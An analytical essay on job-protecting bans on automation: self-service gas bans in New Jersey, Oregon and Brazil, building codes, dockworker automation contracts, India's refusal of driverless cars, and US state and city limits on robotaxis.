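The saving is smaller than most people would guess, and it is uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 17 percent to a little over half. The data mostly predate card readers at the pump. As late as 1993, the company that had installed the most had them at fewer than a quarter of its stations. A station today can run with one cashier or none, so the ban probably protects a larger share of attendants' jobs than it did then.

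The cost to drivers is easier to measure. Johnson and Romeo used data from other states to predict how much self-service gasoline stations in New Jersey and Oregon would have sold without the bans, then estimated how the bans had affected prices and the kinds of stations in business. The Conversation cites an earlier estimate, apparently theirs, that such bans add 3 to 5 cents a gallon.

Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, used Oregon's 2018 change to measure the effect more directly. According to his summary for the Cato Institute, he used daily prices that drivers reported to the app GasBuddy from 2016 to 2019 to compare the rural counties that could now offer self-service with the larger counties that couldn't, before and after the change. Prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon in the rural counties relative to the others.

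The comparison is valid if prices in the two groups of counties would otherwise have moved together. Rural stations could already offer self-service at night, which would make the measured effect a little too small. The Knee center is more skeptical, finding no clear change in Oregon's prices, perhaps because other price swings hid it. But the figure is plausible, since Basker and colleagues' labor saving works out to about 1.8 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars, or a little over 3 cents in 2018 dollars. An industry representative in New Jersey predicted savings of 15 cents or more, which looks far too high.

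At 4.4 cents a gallon, a driver saves 46 cents on a 10.5-gallon fill-up, too little to justify a special trip to Pennsylvania. New Jersey has about 6 million licensed drivers. If each buys the national average of 656 gallons a year, the ban costs them about $173 million a year in total. If it saves all 7,000 attendants' jobs, drivers pay about $25,000 a year for each one. If it saves only a quarter of them, as the older data suggest, they pay nearly $100,000. Melo expects a larger price effect in New Jersey than in rural Oregon because labor costs more there, so both estimates of the cost per job may be low.

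Part of that money buys a service that drivers value, and part of the saving from self-service comes from customers doing the work unpaid. But the job count leaves out jobs the ban prevented. Johnson and Romeo found that the bans slowed the spread of convenience stores that sell gasoline, which employ clerks. New Jersey probably has more attendants and mechanics, and fewer cashiers, than it would have without the ban.

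### Brazil's national ban

Brazil's ban is nationwide, and its stated purpose from the start has been to protect jobs. Ministério de Minas e Energia's *Lei No 9.956, de 12 de janeiro de 2000* (2000) prohibits self-service fuel pumps. The government fines both the station and the distributor that supplies it, doubles the fine for a second offense, and closes the station after a third. Distributor liability gives large companies a reason to make sure their stations comply.

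Aldo Rebelo, the congressman who proposed the law, argued in 1998 that untrained people should not handle fuel, partly because gasoline contains benzene, which causes cancer. He added that self-service would put attendants out of work during a recession. A federal judge in the state of Santa Catarina later pointed out that customers touch a pump occasionally while attendants breathe the fumes all day, so the health risk is at least as good a reason to allow self-service as to ban it.

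That judge, in Justiça Federal's *Procedimento Comum Nº 5000179-29.2022.4.04.7209/SC* (2022), let one local company offer self-service. The company had said it couldn't find enough attendants, and the judge noted that unemployment was 4.3 percent in the state, against an estimated 13.7 percent nationally. The ban was clearly binding for this company. Whether it would bind across Brazil is less clear, because attendants are much cheaper to employ in poorer regions and researchers have had no change in the law to study.

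Brazil's national ban is still in force. At an April 2026 hearing, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), a senator said the country had about 500,000 attendants, and the president of their national federation said there might be none left without the law. He exaggerated, since American stations kept most of their staff at first, but Brazil has far more jobs at stake than New Jersey.

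Attempts to repeal Brazil's ban on self-service fuel pumps have failed or stalled. The Senate shelved a 2018 bill at the end of 2022. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5243, de 2023* (2023) would let stations make up to half their pumps self-service, as Oregon's law does, but since November 2024 the bill has been with the senator assigned to report on it. Cade, the competition authority, lists its own proposal to allow self-service as not adopted.

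### Building codes

A house has to stand where its owner wants to live, but a factory in another state can make many of its parts. American towns regulated the use of these parts through building codes, which set the materials and methods a builder may use. In the 1960s many towns prohibited plastic pipe and preassembled plumbing, both of which reduce the hours plumbers spend on site.

Safety was the official reason for these rules, and the codes don't mention jobs, so evidence of the employment motive comes from comparing towns. In *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, Oster and Quigley (1977) examined which towns had allowed four labor- or cost-saving building methods by 1970, and when. They tested the influence of local building firms, unions, building officials and housing demand. The chief building official's education, union strength and the size of building firms all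 affected how the methods spread. Towns with better-educated officials and larger firms seem to have accepted the methods earlier, and towns with stronger unions later.

A 1983 study by Noam supports the same conclusion. It scored 1,100 communities by how many of 14 new materials and methods they prohibited, weighted by cost. Towns with strong unions had stricter codes, but so did towns with expensive houses, perhaps because their residents wanted to keep poorer people out, so the union result doesn't show how much of the strictness came from workers protecting their jobs. Makers of older materials also gained from the prohibitions.

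*Building Codes and Housing* (Listokin and Hattis 2005) reviewed fifty years of research and found claims that codes raise the cost of a new house by 1 percent to more than 200 percent. A national commission on urban problems estimated in 1969 that excessive requirements could add $1,838 to a basic house that cost about $12,000. The more careful statistical studies find increases of 5 percent or less. Noam's study found that house prices were 4.9 percent higher in a town that prohibited all 14 methods than in a town of average strictness.

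The figures are modest partly because the prohibitions often didn't constrain builders. Listokin and Hattis point out that builders also ignored cheaper methods because of habit, a lack of skills or information, or fear that buyers would object. Many did not use the newer techniques even in towns that allowed them.

The prohibitions also weakened over time. By 1976 more than 90% of local codes followed a model code written by a regional or national association, and the model codes usually allowed the new materials. The federal government helped by making adoption of a model code a condition of urban renewal money, and courts struck down some of the most restrictive local rules. But some towns added their own prohibitions to the model code, so the adoption figure overstates how much building practice changed.

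Homes built per construction worker rose quickly from 1940 to 1970 and then fell sharply, according to *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024). If codes had been the main constraint on housebuilding, productivity should have risen as they loosened. The paper attributes the fall to local limits on the size of building projects, which kept firms too small to gain from large-scale production or invest in new methods. These limits protected neighborhoods and had little to do with jobs. The codes seem to have delayed certain materials by some years in certain towns, with a small effect on the industry as a whole.

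### Ports

A dock crane can't move, but a container can often come through another port. How easily depends on where it is going. Goods for a shop in Brooklyn will nearly always come through New York, while goods for Chicago can arrive through either coast or through Canada. Ports therefore fall between gas stations, whose work can't move, and ribbon looms, whose work can.

Until 1960, longshoremen on the US West Coast worked under rules that spread the work among more people. Crews could lift no more than 2,100 pounds in a sling load. If cargo arrived on a pallet, they often had to take it off and stack it again. In October 1960 their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), agreed to the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers drop these rules and bring in machines. In return, employers promised not to lay off fully registered men because of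 the machines, and paid about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and a minimum weekly income.

Output per hour rose by roughly 40 percent in five years. Much of the early gain came from heavier loads and smaller crews, before the machines arrived. The employers saved far more than they had paid. The men never needed the income guarantee, because Pacific trade was growing quickly, partly through the Vietnam War. The agreement did less for partly registered and casual workers, who had no guarantee. It also didn't settle the question for good, and in 1971 the union struck for more than four months, partly because other workers were packing containers at sites off the docks.

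On the East Coast, an income guarantee protected workers but did not keep the work in place. In the mid-1960s, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) in New York agreed to smaller crews in return for a guaranteed annual income. Containers need large storage yards, so ships moved from the piers of Manhattan and Brooklyn to Newark and Elizabeth in New Jersey. Some New York longshoremen were paid for years with little work to do.

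In London, the dockers' union refused to handle containers at the new terminal in Tilbury, down the Thames, for about two years from early 1968. Shipping lines turned to ports on the Continent and to Felixstowe, a small port on England's east coast whose dockers were outside the national scheme that protected registered dockers' jobs. Felixstowe is now Britain's largest container port. Tilbury might have lost some of this trade anyway, since Felixstowe is closer to the main shipping lanes, but the ban gave Felixstowe a head start when shipping lines were choosing their ports.

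### The current East and Gulf Coast contract

The ILA's current contract with the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents shipping lines and port operators from Maine to Texas, followed a three-day strike in October 2024. Members ratified it in February 2025, and it runs until September 30, 2030. It raises wages by about 62 percent over six years and bars fully automated terminals and equipment that works without any human control. Employers can add partly automated equipment, such as yard cranes that stack containers by themselves while a person supervises, but only with agreed staffing.

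The West Coast suggests what employers might have done without the ILA's limits. The ILWU's 2008 contract let employers automate, but only three of the dozen or so container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have done so since, even though employers had fought for the right to do so. Automated terminals are expensive to build and don't clearly work faster. A 2018 McKinsey industry survey found that automation had cut operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but also productivity by 7 to 15 percent. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The ILA's limits have therefore probably prevented automation at only a few terminals so far.

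Evidence on jobs at the automated terminals comes mainly from the two sides of the dispute. In a 2022 study that the employers paid for, Michael Nacht and Larry Henry found that union members' paid hours had risen 31.5 percent since 2015 at the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, compared with 13.9 percent at the others. The Economic Roundtable, a research group that the ILWU paid, estimated the same year that automation had removed 572 full-time jobs in each of 2020 and 2021. Both could be right if the automated terminals took cargo from their neighbors, since their own hours could then rise while the port as a whole employed fewer people per container.

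Good evidence shows that cargo moves between coasts, but little evidence shows that automation rules are the reason. West Coast ports lost market share to the East and Gulf coasts for most of the two decades before 2023, even though the West Coast allowed automation from 2008 and the other two restricted it. Fear of strikes explains some of the movement. New York overtook Los Angeles as the country's busiest container port for several months in 2022, while the West Coast dockworkers' union (ILWU) was negotiating its contract. Some cargo went back west after that contract was settled and the East and Gulf Coast union (ILA) threatened to strike. The widening of the Panama Canal in 2016 and population growth in the South also helped the eastern ports.

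The likely saving per container is also small. Suppose a terminal spends $200 to handle a container, automation would save a quarter of that, and trucking costs $2.50 a mile. The $50 saving would cover 20 extra miles of trucking, so it would attract only cargo that could already use either port at nearly the same cost, such as containers bound for the Midwest.

### How a negotiated delay differs from a ban

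Workers can trade a contractual restriction for other benefits. The ILWU gave up rules that cost employers a great deal and got pensions and job security for its members, so both sides gained from the machines. New Jersey's gas station attendants can't make that trade, because the legislature controls the ban and the drivers who would save money have no one to bargain for them. The attendants keep their jobs until the legislature repeals the ban, and a repeal needn't compensate them.

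Contracts also expire, so employers and dockworkers have to discuss machines again every few years, when each side knows more about what the machines can do. New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has stayed in place since 1949, although pumps are now far safer and most customers pay by card. But each round of contract talks can end in a strike, and shippers move cargo when they expect one.

Union agreements benefit the people who negotiate them. The West Coast agreement protected fully registered men but not men who might have joined later, whereas a ban on self-service pumps also protects future attendants. A union can also bargain only for the ports it covers. The ILWU represents dockworkers along the whole US West Coast, so shipping lines had few ways around its rules, but the London dockers had no say over Felixstowe.

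## What has India's refusal of driverless cars changed so far?

It is unclear whether India's refusal of driverless cars has stopped anyone from introducing them. On July 24, 2017, Nitin Gadkari, the minister for road transport, said the government would not allow them because they would put people out of work. A taxi ride in Delhi can't be moved elsewhere, so the refusal should hold as firmly as New Jersey's ban on self-service gas. But no company anywhere was selling driverless rides in 2017, and nobody has shown that they would make money in India today.

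### What the ministers have said

In July 2017 Gadkari said that India was short of 2.2 million drivers and that teaching people to drive could employ about 5 million, according to Firstpost's *Driverless cars will not be allowed in India* (2017). He also argued that ride-hailing companies such as Ola and Uber already made money from Indians' driving skills, and that the government would not let them make more by putting the drivers out of work, according to Scroll's *Self-driving cars will not be allowed in India*.

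Gadkari did not rule out changing his mind. Swarajya's *Why Gadkari Need Not Have Fretted About Banning Driverless Cars* quotes a fuller version of the announcement, in which he added, "Maybe some years down the line we won't be able to ignore it." A few months later he told Forbes India that rich countries turn to such technology because they lack workers, while India has plenty of cheap labor. He also said the government might one day try driverless cars as an experiment, according to Inc42's *Driverless Cars Not A Necessity At Present, Electric Vehicles More Essential*.

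Gadkari's later statements were firmer. In September 2019 he said he had told several prominent people who asked to bring driverless vehicles to India that he would refuse "till I am there" (*Won't allow driverless cars in India*, Business Standard). In December 2023 he said, "I will never allow driverless vehicles in India" (Murali, 2023, *Government will never allow driverless cars in India, Gadkari says*). Around the same time he told an audience at a business school in Nagpur that such vehicles suit only countries with small populations (*No autonomous cars in India*, The Kashmir Monitor). He again put jobs ahead of the technology at a road-safety event in September 2025 (Jha, 2025, *Transport Minister Nitin Gadkari Says He Won't Allow Driverless Cars In India*).

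Autocar India's *Nitin Gadkari states no autonomous vehicles for India* is dated October 31, 2025, but its text closely follows Autocar Professional's *No green light for autonomous cars in India*, from July 2017, so the two articles may report the same refusal.

In the newest ministerial statement, on September 2, 2026, commerce minister Piyush Goyal told car-parts makers that India doesn't really need autonomous driving because "we have enough chauffeurs". He also said he couldn't imagine riding in such a car on an Indian road (Nakhwa, Murali and Chaturvedi, 2026, *Autonomous Driving Less Relevant to India, But Its Technology can Improve Safety*). He did not promise to keep the technology out of India.

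### How many jobs are at stake?

Gadkari's figures have changed from one speech to the next. The 2023 number in the table comes from Inc42's *Driverless Cars Will Never Be Allowed In India*.

| When | Who | Drivers or jobs | Shortage of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Gadkari | 5 million people whom training could employ | 2.2 million |
| September 2019 | Gadkari | 4 million drivers, 10 million jobs at risk | 2.5 million |
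| Late 2023 | Gadkari | 7 to 8 million people would lose their jobs | Not given |
| September 2024 | PRS India | About 15 million drivers of two-, three- and four-wheelers, plus about 5 million truck and bus drivers | Not given |

The 2019 figures leave 3.5 million jobs unexplained. Four million drivers and 2.5 million vacancies make 6.5 million jobs, so the total of 10 million must either include people whose work depends on drivers or be a round number. The PRS count is the most reliable because it comes from the government's labor force survey for 2022–23. But it covers many more people than driverless cars would replace, since it includes motorcycle and auto-rickshaw drivers. Some of them would lose passengers to a cheap robotaxi, but a car can't do all their work, especially in narrow lanes. Gadkari's 7 to 8 million might be a fair guess for car and truck drivers alone, though the reports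 of his speech give no source for it.

The claimed shortage weakens the case for a ban, because if more than 2 million driving jobs are vacant, driverless vehicles could fill those first without displacing anyone. Gadkari instead wanted to train people for these jobs. According to Dezeen's *India will ban self-driving cars to protect jobs*, he planned in 2017 to train 500,000 drivers over five years at 100 new centers, which would have filled less than a quarter of the vacancies. The shortage seems to be mainly of skilled drivers in rural areas and in trucking, so Goyal could be right that city families have enough chauffeurs.

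### Is there a ban in law?

No Indian statute or rule expressly forbids driverless cars. Khanderia writes in *Self-Driving Cars and Some (Unintended) Regulatory Barriers in India* that the country has banned them from public roads, but her source is a newspaper report of Gadkari's 2017 remarks. P. Rajalakshmi, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad who works on autonomous navigation, said in November 2025 that India had no specific law or standard procedures for deploying or operating autonomous vehicles (The Week, *Experts stress on govt framing comprehensive framework for operation of autonomous vehicles*, 2025).

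The law is still an obstacle because it was written for human drivers. Section 109 of the Motor Vehicles Act requires whoever is driving a vehicle to have "effective control" of it at all times (Indian Kanoon, *Section 109 in The Motor Vehicles Act, 1988*, 1988). Section 3 requires a driving licence, which software can't hold. The Act's definition of "driver" only adds the person who steers a towed vehicle, so it is of little help to a robotaxi company (Casemine, *Motor Vehicles Act, 1988*, 1988). A taxi with nobody driving it is very probably unlawful on Indian roads, under wording that Parliament passed in 1988 without jobs in mind.

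The government can waive that wording. Section 2B, in force since September 1, 2019, lets it exempt types of vehicles from the Act to promote innovation, research and development (LawX, *Section 2B of The Motor Vehicles Act, 1988*, 1988). Gadkari gave his "till I am there" answer that same month. In practice, India's ban is a minister's decision not to use this power or write new rules.

An exemption for a pilot project would not settle who pays after a crash. PRS India lists six laws that may need amending, including the criminal law on rash driving and the consumer law on defective products. Khanderia adds that the rules on motor accidents provide for death and grave injury but are unclear about other kinds of damage.

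Companies can do a lot of testing without an exemption. The Act's definition of a motor vehicle excludes special vehicles made for use only in factories or other enclosed premises. On public roads, a company can comply with Section 109 by keeping a person behind the wheel and in control, but there is no procedure for getting permission to remove that person.

### What goes on regardless

By late 2023, Hyundai, Mahindra, Honda, MG and BYD offered cars in India that do part of the driving, with Level 1 or 2 features such as automatic braking and adaptive cruise control, according to Murali. Teslas sold there have the same cameras and computers as Teslas elsewhere, but Autocar Professional's *Tesla's Test* describes full self-driving on Indian roads as a long-term bet.

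Several Indian start-ups are developing automated driving technology. Swaayatt Robots has shown a modified Mahindra car steering itself through traffic in Bhopal, and RoshAI, in Kochi, fits self-driving equipment to existing vehicles. Minus Zero, in Bengaluru, is building a driver-assistance system for Indian roads that uses cheap hardware and doesn't need detailed maps, according to Autocar Professional's *Minus Zero Introduces AI-Based Autopilot System for Indian Roads*. It has also partnered with the truck maker Ashok Leyland to develop autonomous trucks, starting with ports, factories and corporate campuses, which are enclosed sites where the law is easiest to satisfy.

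Meanwhile, the government has made driverless-car components easier to use. In June 2026 it ended licensing for the radio frequencies that vehicle radar uses. This should speed up both safety features and future self-driving, according to Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology*. The exemption covers 77 to 81 GHz for radar and the 5.9 GHz band for signals between vehicles, according to Madhyamam's *India eases rules for vehicle safety technologies, boosting path to autonomous driving*.

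In August 2026 the transport ministry issued a draft rule that would require every vehicle to signal to other vehicles by October 2028. The system would warn drivers of emergency braking and likely collisions, according to The Week's *Forget E20, Gadkari now wants cars that talk to each other* (2026). Gadkari's ministry thus accepts technology that helps drivers while refusing driverless cars that would replace them.

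The ministry has nevertheless drafted rules that would cover driverless vehicles. In June 2026 it published draft cybersecurity rules for connected and autonomous vehicles (Abidi, 2026, *India Drafts Mandatory Cybersecurity, Software-Update Rules for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*). New models with Level 3 automation or higher would have to comply from October 2026 and existing ones from April 2027, according to NBM&CW's *MoRTH Proposes Mandatory Vehicle Cybersecurity Rules for Software-Defined Vehicles*. Level 3 still needs a person ready to take over, but "or higher" includes robotaxis. The officials may simply have copied the categories from foreign rules, but they did not exclude vehicles that their minister had said he would never allow.

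### Would robotaxis pay in India?

Cost is the main reason to think the refusal isn't holding back driverless cars yet. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, said in May 2026 that robotaxis cost over $100,000 each and are still more expensive to run than cars with human drivers. He expects them to become cheaper in some high-fare markets after about two more generations of vehicles, but doesn't expect them to be profitable in India for at least five years, according to the Mint interview *Why Uber Is Investing Heavily In India Despite Losses* (2026). Uber depends on Indian drivers and the government's goodwill, so he had reasons to be reassuring, but simple arithmetic supports his view.

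Suppose an ordinary Indian taxi costs $10,000, a robotaxi costs $100,000, and both last five years. The robotaxi then costs $18,000 a year more. If it replaces two shift drivers who each earn $3,000 a year, it saves $6,000, leaving its owner $12,000 a year worse off than with the ordinary taxi. The owner would break even only if the robotaxi's price fell to $40,000. In a country where drivers each earn $40,000 a year, the same robotaxi saves $80,000 a year and recovers the extra $90,000 in about 14 months. Real robotaxis also need remote staff, cleaning and software, which helps explain why Khosrowshahi thinks they are more expensive than drivers even in rich countries.

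Fulton, Shastry and Pai, in *Does It Make Sense For India To Ban Driverless Cars?*, reach a similar result by comparing trip costs. They estimate that the driver accounts for about 20 percent of the cost in India, compared with half or more in the United States. Removing the driver from a 100-rupee trip saves 20 rupees, so the other costs can rise by only a quarter, from 80 to 100 rupees, before the saving is gone. In the United States, they could double. The Indian figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a then-unpublished 2017 survey of on-demand taxi drivers.

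The gap will narrow. In the example above, if robotaxi prices fall by 10 percent a year and drivers' wages rise by 6 percent, the robotaxi breaks even in the seventh year, around 2033. The refusal could start to affect adoption sooner if companies can import cheap Chinese vehicles. The Chinese operator Baidu put the cost of the robotaxi it introduced in 2024 at under $30,000, already below the $40,000 line. But Inc42 reported that Gadkari has also said Tesla can't make cars in China and sell them in India. If the government took the same view of Chinese robotaxis, its trade policy would keep them out even without the refusal.

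Indian roads are the other obstacle. In 2017 an executive at Tata Elxsi, a design and technology firm, told the Economic Times that its system couldn't identify 15 percent of the vehicles on them, partly because owners heavily customize their auto-rickshaws. Swarajya's commentary argued that cows on highways and children playing cricket in side streets would keep driverless cars out for at least fifteen years after they worked in the West. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on cost. Machine vision has improved greatly since 2017, and the same commentary was too pessimistic in guessing that commercial use in America might be a decade away. The refusal also makes the claim hard to check, because nobody can run a driverless trial on a public road.

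### Has it delayed anything?

The best evidence of delay concerns trucks. Minus Zero and Ashok Leyland plan to move from enclosed sites to long-haul routes "pending regulatory changes", according to Outlook Business' *Minus Zero Partners with Ashok Leyland for Autonomous Trucking Solutions*. Both firms have a commercial interest in the trucks, and their citing the law as an obstacle doesn't mean the trucks are ready for the highway.

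Low wages also protect truck drivers from automation less than they protect other drivers. A driverless truck can keep going while a human driver would eat or sleep, so part of the gain comes from using an expensive vehicle for more hours a day. Highways are simpler than city streets, and India is short of truck drivers. However, Indian wages are low enough that a haulier can put two drivers in a truck and run it around the clock.

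Some people apparently wanted to enter India's market for driverless cars, since Gadkari said in 2019 that they had asked him, but he didn't name them or describe their plans. Rajalakshmi described a target of having Level 3 and 4 vehicles in selected urban areas and on controlled routes by 2040. PRS India's table dates Waymo's Level 4 cars to 2018, so India would trail by about 22 years if it met that target. Fink and colleagues report an average lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, which would put the cars' arrival around 2033 even without a refusal. So at most about seven years of the expected lag are unusual, and low wages and poor roads could account for those.

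### Have engineering and investment moved abroad?

Companies could move driverless-car engineering out of India, though not the rides themselves, but there is little sign so far that they have. Uber employs more than 3,000 engineers in India and plans a data center there, although it's unclear from the interview how many of them, if any, work on robotaxis. Minus Zero has stayed in Bengaluru. Its deal with Ashok Leyland may extend to joint products for international markets, according to Inc42's *Autonomous driving tech startup Minus Zero partners truck maker Ashok Leyland*. An Indian firm could therefore develop driverless trucks at home and sell them in countries that allow them.

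Nobody seems to have counted the engineers or the money that went elsewhere because of the refusal, and no count would include investors who never considered India. The theory that larger markets attract more invention suggests the loss to global development is small, because India's low fares and driver wages mean it adds little to what a robotaxi maker expects to earn. India's own developers probably lose more. A system that copes with Indian traffic might sell well in other countries with similar roads, but a company proves that such a system works by running it without a driver. If India opens its roads in the 2030s, foreign firms will arrive with many years of driverless experience.

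A firm's response depends on how long it expects the refusal to last, as it did for the workshop that had to decide whether to wait out a loom ban. A firm that expects the refusal to be permanent should leave, while one that expects it to end with the current minister's tenure can wait. Ashok Leyland and Minus Zero have evidently chosen to wait.

### The argument over waiting

Fulton and colleagues gave the best early defense of waiting, based mainly on traffic and pollution rather than jobs. Many Indians already share rides in buses, minibuses and auto-rickshaws. If driverless cars made it cheap to travel alone, people would leave shared transport and make both problems worse. But Fulton and colleagues also put the driver at only a fifth of the cost of a trip, so removing the driver can't cut fares by more than a fifth. The added traffic would probably be modest until wages rise.

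Critics in 2017 compared Gadkari to the unions that fought computers. Unnikrishnan (2017) recalled the 1980s protests in Kerala in *Nitin Gadkari barb on driverless cars* and called the hostility to technology a historic blunder. A columnist wrote in Open Magazine's *How to Manually Steer Backwards* that the strikes of that era had achieved nothing but noise. The bank clerks' record supports Gadkari more than these critics allowed, since the clerks kept their jobs while their limits on computers held. But they gave up those limits in steps, by agreement, while Gadkari has offered drivers no plan for when the refusal ends.

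Road deaths are the more serious objection. India recorded 168,491 in 2022, according to Murali. If driverless taxis did 1 percent of the country's driving and halved the associated deaths, about 840 fewer people would die each year. They are unlikely to reach that share soon at present prices, so the refusal has probably led to few deaths so far, but that number would grow as the taxis became affordable. Speed limiters in ordinary taxis could prevent some road deaths without replacing drivers, since about 73 percent of India's road accidents in 2022 involved speeding, according to PRS India.

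## What have limits on driverless vehicles done in other countries?

In the United States, unlike India, companies sell driverless rides in some cities while other cities keep them out. Robotaxi trips grew from 50,000 a week to 500,000 in two years, John Stossel wrote in Reason in July 2026. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, up from 700 in early 2025, according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026). None of those cars carries paying passengers in New York, Boston or Minneapolis. Resistance in these three cities has had little visible effect on the industry elsewhere, mainly because companies have had plenty of other cities that were easier to enter.

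### Who can refuse

American states decide who may drive on their roads, and the federal government sets safety standards for the vehicles. Arizona, Texas, Florida and Georgia allow driverless cars and leave cities little power to refuse them. In California, two state agencies issue the permits. In 2023, one of them let robotaxis charge for rides at all hours, despite objections from San Francisco's officials.

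Since then, California cities have mostly had to ask others for help. San Francisco took its complaints about traffic jams and stalled cars to the federal government (DiFeliciantonio 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). San Diego's council called for more safeguards after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Both cities cited safety or traffic as their concern.

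Elsewhere, opponents can often limit driverless vehicles without a new law, by stopping companies from changing existing laws that assume a human driver. In 2026, bills to widen the use of driverless vehicles had stalled in at least eight states by May, and groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had worked against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). Brian Chau, who runs a technology policy group, estimated that unions account for 78 percent of the organizations opposing driverless vehicles and close to 70 percent of the money spent, though he concedes that these measures are imperfect, Veronique de Rugy wrote in Reason.

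### Massachusetts and Boston

The Massachusetts governor's office dropped its driverless-car plan after union objections, and the plan never reached a vote. Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary, raised it with labor leaders in April and May 2026. They feared it would spread to trucking and public transportation, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026). The economic development bill went ahead without the plan, and neither chamber put it back.

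The unions' own bill, which would have required a human back-up driver in every driverless car, also failed. Legislators sent it to a dead-end study in March, MASSterList reported. The unions lost little, since the existing law stayed in place.

Both sides say the public supports them. In a union-funded poll of 500 Massachusetts voters, three quarters opposed driverless vehicles and 68 percent wanted a human operator on board. Waymo pointed to a petition with more than 40,000 signatures and said that opinion reverses once people can try the cars. If Waymo is right, refusing to allow the cars helps preserve public support for the refusal, much as New Jersey's drivers have come to like having someone else pump their gas.

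Boston's council has been considering an ordinance on driverless cars, sponsored by Henry Santana and Erin Murphy, since August 2025. Its title mentions workers, emergency crews and residents, according to the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the ordinance would bar service until the city set permit requirements, and then require a human safety operator in every car. Santana said it was meant to protect jobs from a "robotaxi takeover", according to Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2025). A Waymo spokesman said the city would be banning the cars "based entirely on vibes", according to The Daily Upside's *Will Boston Wage War on Waymo?*. The committee's chair said that October that the text needed more work, and no vote seems to have followed.

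Waymo still announced in February 2026 that it would return to Boston to test for a future service (Waymo, 2026). Motional, a driverless-car developer headquartered in the city, chose Las Vegas for its first driverless service. Its engineers can stay in Boston while its cars run in Nevada, so the city has lost a smaller share of the industry than Basel's rivals lost of the ribbon trade.

### New York

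In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting the state start approving driverless tests outside New York City. Taxi drivers, labor groups and some legislators objected, according to Newsday. Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19, and a spokesperson said "the support was not there", as Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026) reported. A drivers' group linked to Uber welcomed the decision, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026).

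A state senator, Luis Sepulveda, wants to go further and forbid any for-hire vehicle to operate without a person driving it. He told Stossel that robotaxis would destroy more than 100,000 jobs "almost overnight" and that Waymo should pay for the disruption. Such a payment would be similar to the tax that economists prefer to a ban, but his bill would impose a ban.

New York City's mayor, taxi owners and unions also oppose Waymo (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). The company had a six-month permit to test there, with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

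In September 2026, Tesla launched its Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, in six cities in Texas and Florida. Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* that Tesla was testing a version there with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. According to Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, the city's transportation department said this counted as supervised driving and needed no permit. Tesla can therefore gather experience on New York's streets without the approval that Waymo had to obtain. It still pays for a driver, so it isn't evading the ban on driverless service, but the ban does little to slow its learning.

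Companies have also tried to change the law. Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026). This total is a poor measure of lobbying on robotaxis, because an Uber-backed group that campaigned for changes to insurance rules reported $12.7 million on its own.

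### Minneapolis and the states around it

The Minneapolis rule on paid safety monitors for driverless cars grew out of concern for thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers, most of them immigrants, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars* (2025). The monitor would have needed a license and immediate access to the steering and brakes. The rule was stricter than Oregon's for gas stations, which lets one attendant look after several pumps. The Minneapolis council approved its rule on October 1, 2026 (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026).

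Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey called the ordinance a back-door ban, and its supporters promised to try again after they failed to override his veto, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The rule would have taken effect only in October 2027. When council members proposed it, Waymo had been testing in the area for ten months with fewer than ten cars, all with drivers. Neither the ordinance nor the veto has changed what is on the road yet. The state may settle the question first, since Minnesota has no law specific to automated vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025). Mass Transit's *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles* describes two rival bills in the state legislature. One would stop cities from setting their own limits. The other, which labor advocates support,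 would ban the cars until an advisory board had studied them, and then require a human operator.

Illinois and Portland are at the same stage. Illinois legislators have stalled on a pilot program while Waymo maps Chicago (Shepherd 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). Portland is debating caps on fleet size, and Waymo is mapping there too (Pickar 2026, *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*). Mapping costs less than running a service, so a company can afford to map a city that may not allow the service.

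A federal law could take the decision away from states and cities. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have barred states from setting their own standards for how automated vehicles are designed and perform, but the Senate never passed it. States would have kept control of licensing, insurance and traffic law, so it is unclear whether even that bill would have overridden a rule requiring a human driver. The Trump administration supports the industry in seeking new legislation, but Congress had not passed any by May 2026.

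### Trucks in California

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard any self-driving truck over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters backed them, citing road safety and truckers' jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. In 2023 he argued that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had enough power to regulate the trucks, and he asked the state's labor agency to work on the effects on jobs.

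The vetoes made little difference, because the department's own rules already kept driverless trucks of that weight off public roads. In April 2025 the department proposed letting companies test them in stages, starting with a driver on board.

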